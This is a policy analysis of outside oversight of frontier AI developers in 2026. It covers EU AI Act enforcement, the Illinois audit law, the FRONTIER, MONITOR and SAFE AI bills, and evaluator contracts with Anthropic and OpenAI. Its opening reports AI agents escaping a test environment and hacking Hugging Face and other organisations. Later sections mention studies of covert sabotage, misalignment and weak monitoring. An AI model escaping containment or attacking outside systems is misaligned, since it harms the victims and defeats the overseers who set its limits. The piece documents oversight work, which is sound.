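The Commission's new powers had an early test. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a mistake by Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had given the model access to the real internet. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*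 reported that both companies told the Commission before the public.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The office sent one set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In the other, it asked developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models.

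In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the AI Office was enforcing the rules. The office had sent requests to Anthropic and OpenAI after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November.

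The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company by 4 December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning to do so as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said publicly only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

#### Are models in testing exempt?

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

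That argument is weak on the wording, because the exemption depends on whether the developer has released the model, and an escape is not a release. The exemption does exclude "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing the models as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar approach, treating the hacks as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code also supports this argument, since signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If any of the models involved was already on sale, the exemption would not cover later tests of it.

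The companies could also object to the timing. The hacks happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The developers' duties had applied since August 2025, but a court might hesitate to uphold a fine for conduct that predates the power to impose one. The Commission would have a stronger case if it showed that a company's risk assessment was still inadequate in the autumn.

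The answer will also affect what evaluators can see. If the exemption covers everything a developer does before release, the Commission may have no right to examine a model that the developer uses only for its own research, however capable the model is.

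## Illinois and Congress: giving AI auditors a right of access

The European Commission can demand access to a frontier model, but outside evaluators in Europe still depend on a voluntary code. Illinois, by contrast, will require the largest AI developers to open their records to a private auditor from 2028, while the state will receive only a redacted report. Congress is considering bills that would give outsiders much stronger rights than Illinois does.

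### California and New York: publication without an audit

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) came first. Both require developers to write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish reports on their models and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Neither requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Cooley.

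The public therefore relies on the developer's own account. If the developer leaves out a passage as a trade secret, readers can't tell whether it described a training method or a failed test. An auditor who had read the full document could tell them whether the public version was misleading, without revealing the secret.

### Illinois: an auditor who sees more than the state

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an audit to similar duties. The act covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, but the audit applies only to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $200 million in revenue is exempt from the audit, even if it spends billions of dollars on training.

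From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The companies must also hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days to find an auditor.

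The auditor checks whether the company did what the Act and its own framework require, but does not have to judge whether the framework is adequate. Suppose a company promises to test whether each model can help someone make biological weapons, and then runs a short, easy test. The auditor could truthfully report that the company kept its promise. Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act have a similar problem because they base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks.

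#### Access and independence

The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted versions of whatever it published under the Act. The clause mentions only materials, so an auditor who wants to interview an engineer or query a model would have to argue that the clause covers this too, or get the company's consent.

The company may make the auditor read documents on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and take no notes or copies. The Act does not limit how strict these conditions can be. An auditor who had to read thousands of pages of test transcripts without taking notes would struggle to support any detailed finding. The Act also provides no procedure for disputes over access, although the auditor must describe the information it reviewed and could mention any gap in that description.

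The company chooses and pays the auditor, and no state agency licenses auditors. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must show competence, which includes having employed or contracted with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably meet that test by hiring a few specialists.

#### Who receives the report

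Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If they ask for access to the report, the Act still gives them only the redacted version. The company keeps the full text for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

Redactions must be necessary to protect trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe and justify each one as fully as it can without revealing the protected information. No official has the power to review a redaction. The attorney general could presumably sue for the full text, arguing that a redaction was unnecessary, but that would be slow.

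An auditor hired by the company may know more about its failures than the attorney general who has to enforce the law, because no clause requires the company to give the state the full report. European regulators receive the full audit of a large platform, along with the reasons for anything cut from the public version. The Illinois legislature seems to have expected officials to hold full reports at least sometimes, since it exempted those reports and auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests.

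The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. The Act lists failing to have an audit as a violation but does not list refusing to show the auditor a file, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the file was not the audit the Act requires.

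### The FRONTIER Act's two inspectors

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would create two kinds of inspector. A compliance auditor, much like the one in Illinois, would check whether a company follows its own framework. The largest developers would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor with a federal licence, to judge whether their safety measures are good enough.

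| | Illinois auditor | Federal compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Licence | None | None | From the Commerce Department |
| Access | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | The same |
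| Conditions the company may set | Security protocols, with no stated limit | Security protocols, with no stated limit | Only reasonable, narrowly tailored ones |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| What the government receives | Redacted report | Redacted report, and apparently the full one too | Full report, at the same time as the company |

The spending test would cover the start-up that Illinois leaves out, because a company that spends billions of dollars on training needs only modest revenue to qualify.

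Two clauses of the bill conflict over which version of the compliance auditor's report officials can see. One gives them access to a redacted copy. The other requires a company that redacts anything it publishes to send the full version to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the scheme. The second rule is better because it lets someone outside the company check the redactions.

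#### What the IVO has to decide

An IVO would assess whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both.

This standard could be quite lenient. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion in damage, an expected loss of $20 million, and its users gain $1 billion from it. An IVO that simply compared the benefits with the expected loss would pass the model, because the benefits are 50 times larger, but one that gave extra weight to disasters might not. The bill does not specify which method to use, so the decision depends heavily on which IVO the company hires.

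#### How a firm wins and loses a licence

A firm that wants a licence must submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan covers the tests and measurements the firm would use, how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them, and how it would keep its methods up to date. It also lists any subcontractors and the staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary may grant a licence only after finding that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels on particular risks would advise on these decisions.

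The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence on any of these grounds:

- The plan was materially misleading, or the firm departed from it in a way that seriously impaired its work.
- A change compromised the firm's independence.
- New technology made its methods obsolete.
- It broke its duties under the bill.
- Models that it had verified did not achieve acceptable risk mitigation.

The last ground makes an IVO answerable for its results as well as its methods. Its only defence is that it found the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. Suppose an IVO approves a model in March, and in June criminals use the model to shut down a chain of hospitals. The IVO could lose its licence for missing the danger, even if it followed its approved plan exactly, but it could keep the licence if it had recommended a stronger filter that the company never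 installed.

This gives IVOs a good reason to look hard for problems. It also encourages them to recommend every precaution they can think of, because a long list of corrections protects their licences. A developer that receives a long list may not know which few recommendations are important.

#### Access to unredacted material

A developer must give its IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. The duty covers models the developer uses only internally. The Commission may lack authority over such models under the EU's AI Act.

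The clause on IVOs' access does not mention model weights or white-box access. Both would fall under "systems" if an IVO could show why it needed them. Its plan would help it do so, because a developer could hardly call access to a model's internal activity unnecessary if the Under Secretary had approved a plan that relies on studying it.

Any security protocols the developer imposes on an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. American courts use that phrase for restrictions that go little or no further than their purpose requires. Requiring the IVO to read training records on a monitored laptop in the developer's office would probably meet this standard, because a copy could reach a competitor. A ban on all notes probably would not, because the developer could instead check the notes for secrets before they left the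 building.

However, the clause on IVOs omits cybersecurity, public safety and national security, which protocols for a compliance auditor may also protect. The omission would not matter for model weights, which are trade secrets as well as a security risk. It could matter for a record of a weakness that a model found in a power company's network, because disclosure could endanger the power company even if the developer has no trade secret to protect. Congress could fix this by using the longer list in both clauses and keeping the narrow-tailoring requirement.

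The IVO's report must describe any material limit on its scope, access or information. METR had to negotiate for a similar right when it studied Anthropic. Under the bill, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't remove a complaint about access before the government reads it.

If the two sides disagree about what is reasonably necessary, the IVO can refer the matter to the US attorney general, who can go to court. The bill provides no quicker route, such as an arbitrator or a technical panel. A lawsuit could easily last longer than the six months between reports.

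#### From the report to a ruling on redactions

The bill sets deadlines for most of the steps that follow a report. In this example, the IVO delivers its report on 1 March, everyone uses the full time allowed, and a state attorney general objects to a redaction five days after publication.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The IVO sends its full report to the developer and the Under Secretary |
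| 14 | 15 March | The developer tells the IVO how it will correct any problems |
| 21 | 22 March | The IVO gives its opinion on whether the corrections are adequate |
| 30 | 31 March | The developer sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and the redacted report |
| 35 | 5 April | The state attorney general challenges a redaction as too broad |
| 65 | 5 May | The Under Secretary rules |

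The public would therefore wait more than two months to learn whether the developer had cut too much. By then, more than a third of the time until the next report could have passed.

The Under Secretary may read the full report in private to decide whether a redaction was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, the developer's methods of preventing risks, public safety, national security or personal privacy. This is a better system than Illinois's, where no official can review a redaction. But only the Under Secretary, the US attorney general and state attorneys general who have joined the scheme can start a review. The IVO can't, although it knows better than anyone whether a redaction hides an important weakness.

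The bill also does not say what happens after the ruling. Presumably the developer would have to publish the passage, because a report with improper cuts breaches the duty to publish, which carries a daily penalty. The European Commission must give a company at least a week to go to court before disclosing information the company calls secret. The FRONTIER Act should give developers the same opportunity, since nobody can undo a publication if a judge later disagrees with the Under Secretary.

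#### Ten days of refused access

A developer that violates the access rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continues, so refusing an IVO's request for ten days could cost it up to $10 million. Illinois does not penalize each day separately, so the same refusal would cost at most $1 million there as a first violation.

A developer that barely qualifies, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day, and the maximum fine would cost it more than a fifth of that. But a company with revenue of $36.5 billion a year takes in $100 million a day and would lose only 1% of it. Such a company might be willing to pay $10 million to delay a bad report until after a product launch. Microsoft kept its protocol prices too high for 488 days, even though the European Commission could fine it up to €3 million a day for most of that time.

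The US attorney general, or a participating state attorney general, can also ask for an injunction. An injunction may deter a rich company more than the fine, because defying a court order can bring further sanctions.

#### Freedom of information and immunity

Assessment reports and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives would be exempt from federal freedom-of-information requests. Agencies can already withhold much confidential business information under the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling on food stamp data, but with the exemption they would not have to justify each refusal.

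The exemption would not protect copies held by the states. State attorneys general who join the scheme may receive the IVO's reports, and one clause appears to entitle them to the full version. Their states' public-records laws would determine what they had to release, so a developer would have to worry about the participating state with the weakest protection for trade secrets. Congress could solve this by extending the exemption to every copy a state receives under the Act.

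IVOs would also have broad immunity from lawsuits. If a catastrophic risk from a model materialised, an IVO that had assessed the model and held a licence at the time could be sued only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a model shut down a port and caused $2 billion in losses, the port's owner could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had lied in its report.

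Some immunity is arguably justified, because one lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt almost any small firm, and few would take the work without protection. But the bill goes too far in protecting IVOs that lie. It prohibits them from knowingly misrepresenting anything material but sets fines only for developers. A dishonest IVO would mainly risk losing its licence, though the general law against false statements to the federal government might also apply.

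The immunity would not normally cover leaks. If an IVO's employee passed a training method to a competitor, the developer could still sue for trade secret misappropriation, because the loss would come from the leak and not from a catastrophe.

### The revised bill and its competitors

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* named SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the bill's targets. Under that version, the Illinois audit might never have begun. The bill grew out of a broader draft, which Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. He nevertheless thought its restrictions on the states made it harmful overall.

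On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would override weaker state laws and keep more protective ones. The full text had not appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not joined the new version.

Two other proposals appeared at about the same time. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act in November and then released a discussion draft. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

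| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | One Democrat | One Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Who inspects | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Test a model must meet | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government standards, with testing before even internal use |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
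| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

None of these bills was law on 4 December 2026.

#### What inspectors would see, and who would keep the secrets

Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would probably learn the most. They would work inside the company and test a model before employees began using it, whereas a visiting auditor has to know what to ask for. They would also see unreleased products and research plans that have little to do with safety, which would put more of the company's secrets at risk.

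It is already a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, but that law does not cover a private IVO. The July FRONTIER text protects secrets through the developer's own security protocols, confidentiality duties that extend to subcontractors, and rules the Under Secretary would write for handling sensitive reports. These measures could work well, but a company would have to enforce a confidentiality agreement itself rather than rely on prosecutors, as it could under the criminal law.

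The MONITOR Act has an advantage in enforcing access, because a company that needs approval to release a model has a strong reason to answer an inspector's questions: each day of delay costs it sales. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company's refusal to open some files would not prove such a risk. A product licence would also help the government answer a takings claim, as it did in Monsanto's case.

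#### Prospects

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review developers regularly and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, so it is closer to the July version of the FRONTIER Act than to the bills that followed. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is drafting a separate bill on testing and auditing.

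Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027.

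Access would be slow even if Congress voted quickly. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, evaluators could start in September 2028, months after Illinois's audit requirement begins. The FRONTIER Act would be no faster. Under the July text, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the first one with room for a client was licensed. If the Under Secretary used all 180 days and licensed a firm on the last day, developers would have until about 18 months after the bill became law to hire one.

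### Private verifiers or government inspectors

Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, thinks AI is too hard to measure and changes too fast for fixed rules. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". A government that wrote a detailed test into regulation might need a year to replace it, whereas an IVO could change its methods as soon as models could recognise the old ones. Several IVOs could also try different approaches, and the government could see which ones found real problems.

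The IVOs would be competing for developers' business, though. Under the July bill, the developer picks its IVO, and nothing in the text stops it from switching after a critical report. X did this under the Digital Services Act, and its new auditor gave no conclusion on the duties the Commission was investigating. A developer that can read several firms' reports will see which firm is the most lenient, so firms that want its business have a reason to be lenient.

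The threat of losing a licence is supposed to prevent this, but catastrophes are rare. Suppose a careless IVO has a 2% chance each year that one of its clients' models causes a disaster. It would have about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, and it would collect fees throughout. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence earlier, after a near miss or a failed test, but would have to rely mainly on the IVO itself to report it.

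There may also be too few qualified firms. To allow for this, the July bill delays the duty to hire an IVO until one has room for a client, lets IVOs subcontract specialist work, and provides for yearly Government Accountability Office reports on the market. The shortage could become acute sooner, because the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. A small market would also weaken the threat of revocation. If only three firms held licences and each worked for two developers, the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke one firm's licence because that would leave a third of the industry without an assessor.

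The independence rule makes the shortage worse, because a strict reading of "independent from the artificial intelligence industry" would exclude many experienced testers. A looser reading would let in firms that hope for more work from the same clients. The EU's approach of weighing an expert's recent contracts, without an automatic ban, seems sensible.

Supporters of government inspectors want to avoid the commercial relationship between auditor and company. "No industry gets to police itself," Rep. Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A government evaluator can give a bad result without losing a client. Hashim and colleagues rated the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, partly because of these evaluators, but criticised its slow start.

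Government inspectors have weaknesses too. The agency would have to compete with AI companies for the same experts, probably at much lower pay. Evaluators who spend years in one company's offices can come to share its staff's views, and some will want jobs there. A president who favoured the industry could weaken every inspection by cutting the agency's staff, whereas private auditors would keep working as long as the law required companies to hire them.

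Who chooses the inspector probably matters more than who employs it. If the Under Secretary assigned an IVO to each developer and the developers paid into a common fund, an IVO would gain nothing by being lenient, and Congress could keep the variety of methods that Fathom wants. The July bill already contains part of what this would need, because it lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. If a second IVO did that work, the government would learn whether the first had been too lenient with its client without waiting for a disaster.

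## Access by contract: outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

While Congress debated, the evaluators who worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 had only the rights the companies gave them by contract. Those rights grew considerably between June and November, but each company still decided which evaluators received them.

### Testing under non-disclosure agreements

When METR tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, it worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 or test the version that OpenAI released.

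In June 2026 the formal terms were much the same. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results. But access had improved, as OpenAI let METR read the model's raw reasoning and query a version with its guardrails removed.

By then METR had also found a way to tell readers whether redactions mattered without revealing their contents. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR told readers that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text said so. In March, METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the company's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. Readers still have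 to trust METR's judgment, since they can't see the missing passages.

### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed public record of such an arrangement comes from the investigation of the Hugging Face hack in July 2026. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms and the findings.

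The two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, although it had described related events before and after those dates. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR had earlier listed the last of these among the things such an investigation should cover.

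OpenAI planned for two days on its premises. The work took six, over three visits, because the first sets of transcripts were incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of the relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Not yet known |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

METR found the gap because it had a separate record of messages the agents had sent. It picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author's transcript. Of 15 messages about the attack, it could at first trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and got the 30% figure. With the final set of transcripts, METR matched 99 of 100 messages to an agent. An auditor with only the transcripts could not have run this check, so an independent record is worth asking for even if it contains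 little of interest.

On 3 August, between the first two visits, METR had proposed a broader set of data but offered to continue without it and describe the limitations. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying that the full set would take much longer to assemble. It supplied the broader data after METR's next draft reported that most of the relevant activity was probably missing. The prospect of METR publishing that limitation may have helped it get the data, though OpenAI also deserves credit for supplying it. OpenAI made nine researchers available for questions and provided about $400,000 in credits for running its models. METR could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

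#### Redactions and softer changes

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. Citing intellectual property, it limited METR to 30 quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. METR's private report had quoted more than 100 passages, so METR paraphrased some of the others, marking them with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures, part of an agent's name and some details of METR's methods. A hundred short quotations would be poor training data for a rival, but they might reveal something about how OpenAI teaches its models to reason.

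OpenAI sent comments four times before METR published the report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account. In response, METR corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

METR also admitted that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. The admission makes the report more trustworthy, but it also exposes a weakness in the arrangement, since a list of redactions doesn't show where an evaluator has softened its own wording.

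### The September pledges and the White House accord

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. In it he promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with continuing access to its staff and systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence", according to Reuters.

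Later that month President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but does not explain how the reviews should work. Trump called it "morally binding", which leaves nobody to enforce it. On 3 December his officials and six signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) set some dates, which CNA (2026) reported:

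- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that stop models from using computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board review their compliance by the same date.

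A company could meet the December deadline by hiring almost anyone, including a firm it already does business with. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture may still do the work honestly, but a quarrel with Anthropic could put that partnership at risk as well as the evaluation fee.

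In September, a group of evaluators had set out their minimum conditions in a public letter: independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The evaluators also said that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture does not appear to meet.

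### The dispute over editorial control

After making their public promises, the companies still had to negotiate the contract terms with evaluators. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one of Reuters' sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Reuters did not report similar progress at OpenAI.

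The companies feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would carry what they learned to rivals. The two sides were discussing observers and a ban on working at two companies at once. METR already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename (METR 2026). The companies' fears have some basis. METR's *Updates* records that earlier in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

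Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic said the story did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Anthropic told evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but with new evaluators it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose major redactions.

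A company's right to redact a report can be close to a right to approve it. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies put such clauses in many ordinary contracts, but most of what those contractors produce is not secret. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, so the same clause could let the company block most of a report. A useful contract therefore has to list what the company may remove.

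### The terms Anthropic gave METR

On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced terms that met much of this proposal. Six METR employees received company laptops, desks and access to internal systems, roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

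Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may explain the nature of a redaction and dispute it in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors.

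METR is the only evaluator with the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level will see less but have similar publication rights. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Reuters reported that Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

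Anthropic can reasonably restrict new evaluators' access at first, since it needs to know that they can keep secrets. Restricting what they publish is harder to defend, because an evaluator that hopes to move to a higher level has a reason to soften its first report. Anthropic could also protect its secrets at every level with the redaction rules it already applies to METR.

### OpenAI's four agreements

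On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi quoted the announcements at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will study | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One run, where METR had proposed a broad survey |
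| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR now works with both companies, so any agreement to keep evaluators from working in two places at once must apply to individuals and not to whole organisations. That is a sensible compromise, because an organisation that works at several companies can compare them, and barring its staff from moving between projects still limits leaks.

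OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a weekend, for example, Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the assessment. The rule guards against Apollo publishing an employee's mistake or guess as a finding. But it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence that embedded evaluators are best placed to collect, because evaluators may not have access to the logs they would need to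 verify a claim themselves.

Thezvi welcomed the projects and the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, they can speak only to certain staff, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This criticism seems fair, because an evaluator with a fixed question and a few weeks to answer it is more like a visiting specialist than an employee, though each of the four studies could produce valuable research.

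#### The three dismissals

In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni also said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside evaluators.

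People outside OpenAI cannot easily judge who is right, because that depends on what the three disclosed and what they had permission to disclose. Whoever is right, the dispute could affect evaluators, because employees who do not know which conversations are allowed will probably say less in all of them.

### What Anthropic's public report left out

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much a reader can miss without access to the private version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal text, under terms that predated the October announcement. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after comments from Anthropic.

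They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and considered its report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was worse than the published evidence suggested.

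Such a critical review appeared uncut, which counts in Anthropic's favour. But even an unused veto does some harm, because readers can't know whether the company has blocked other reviews.

The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report described a significant acceleration, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

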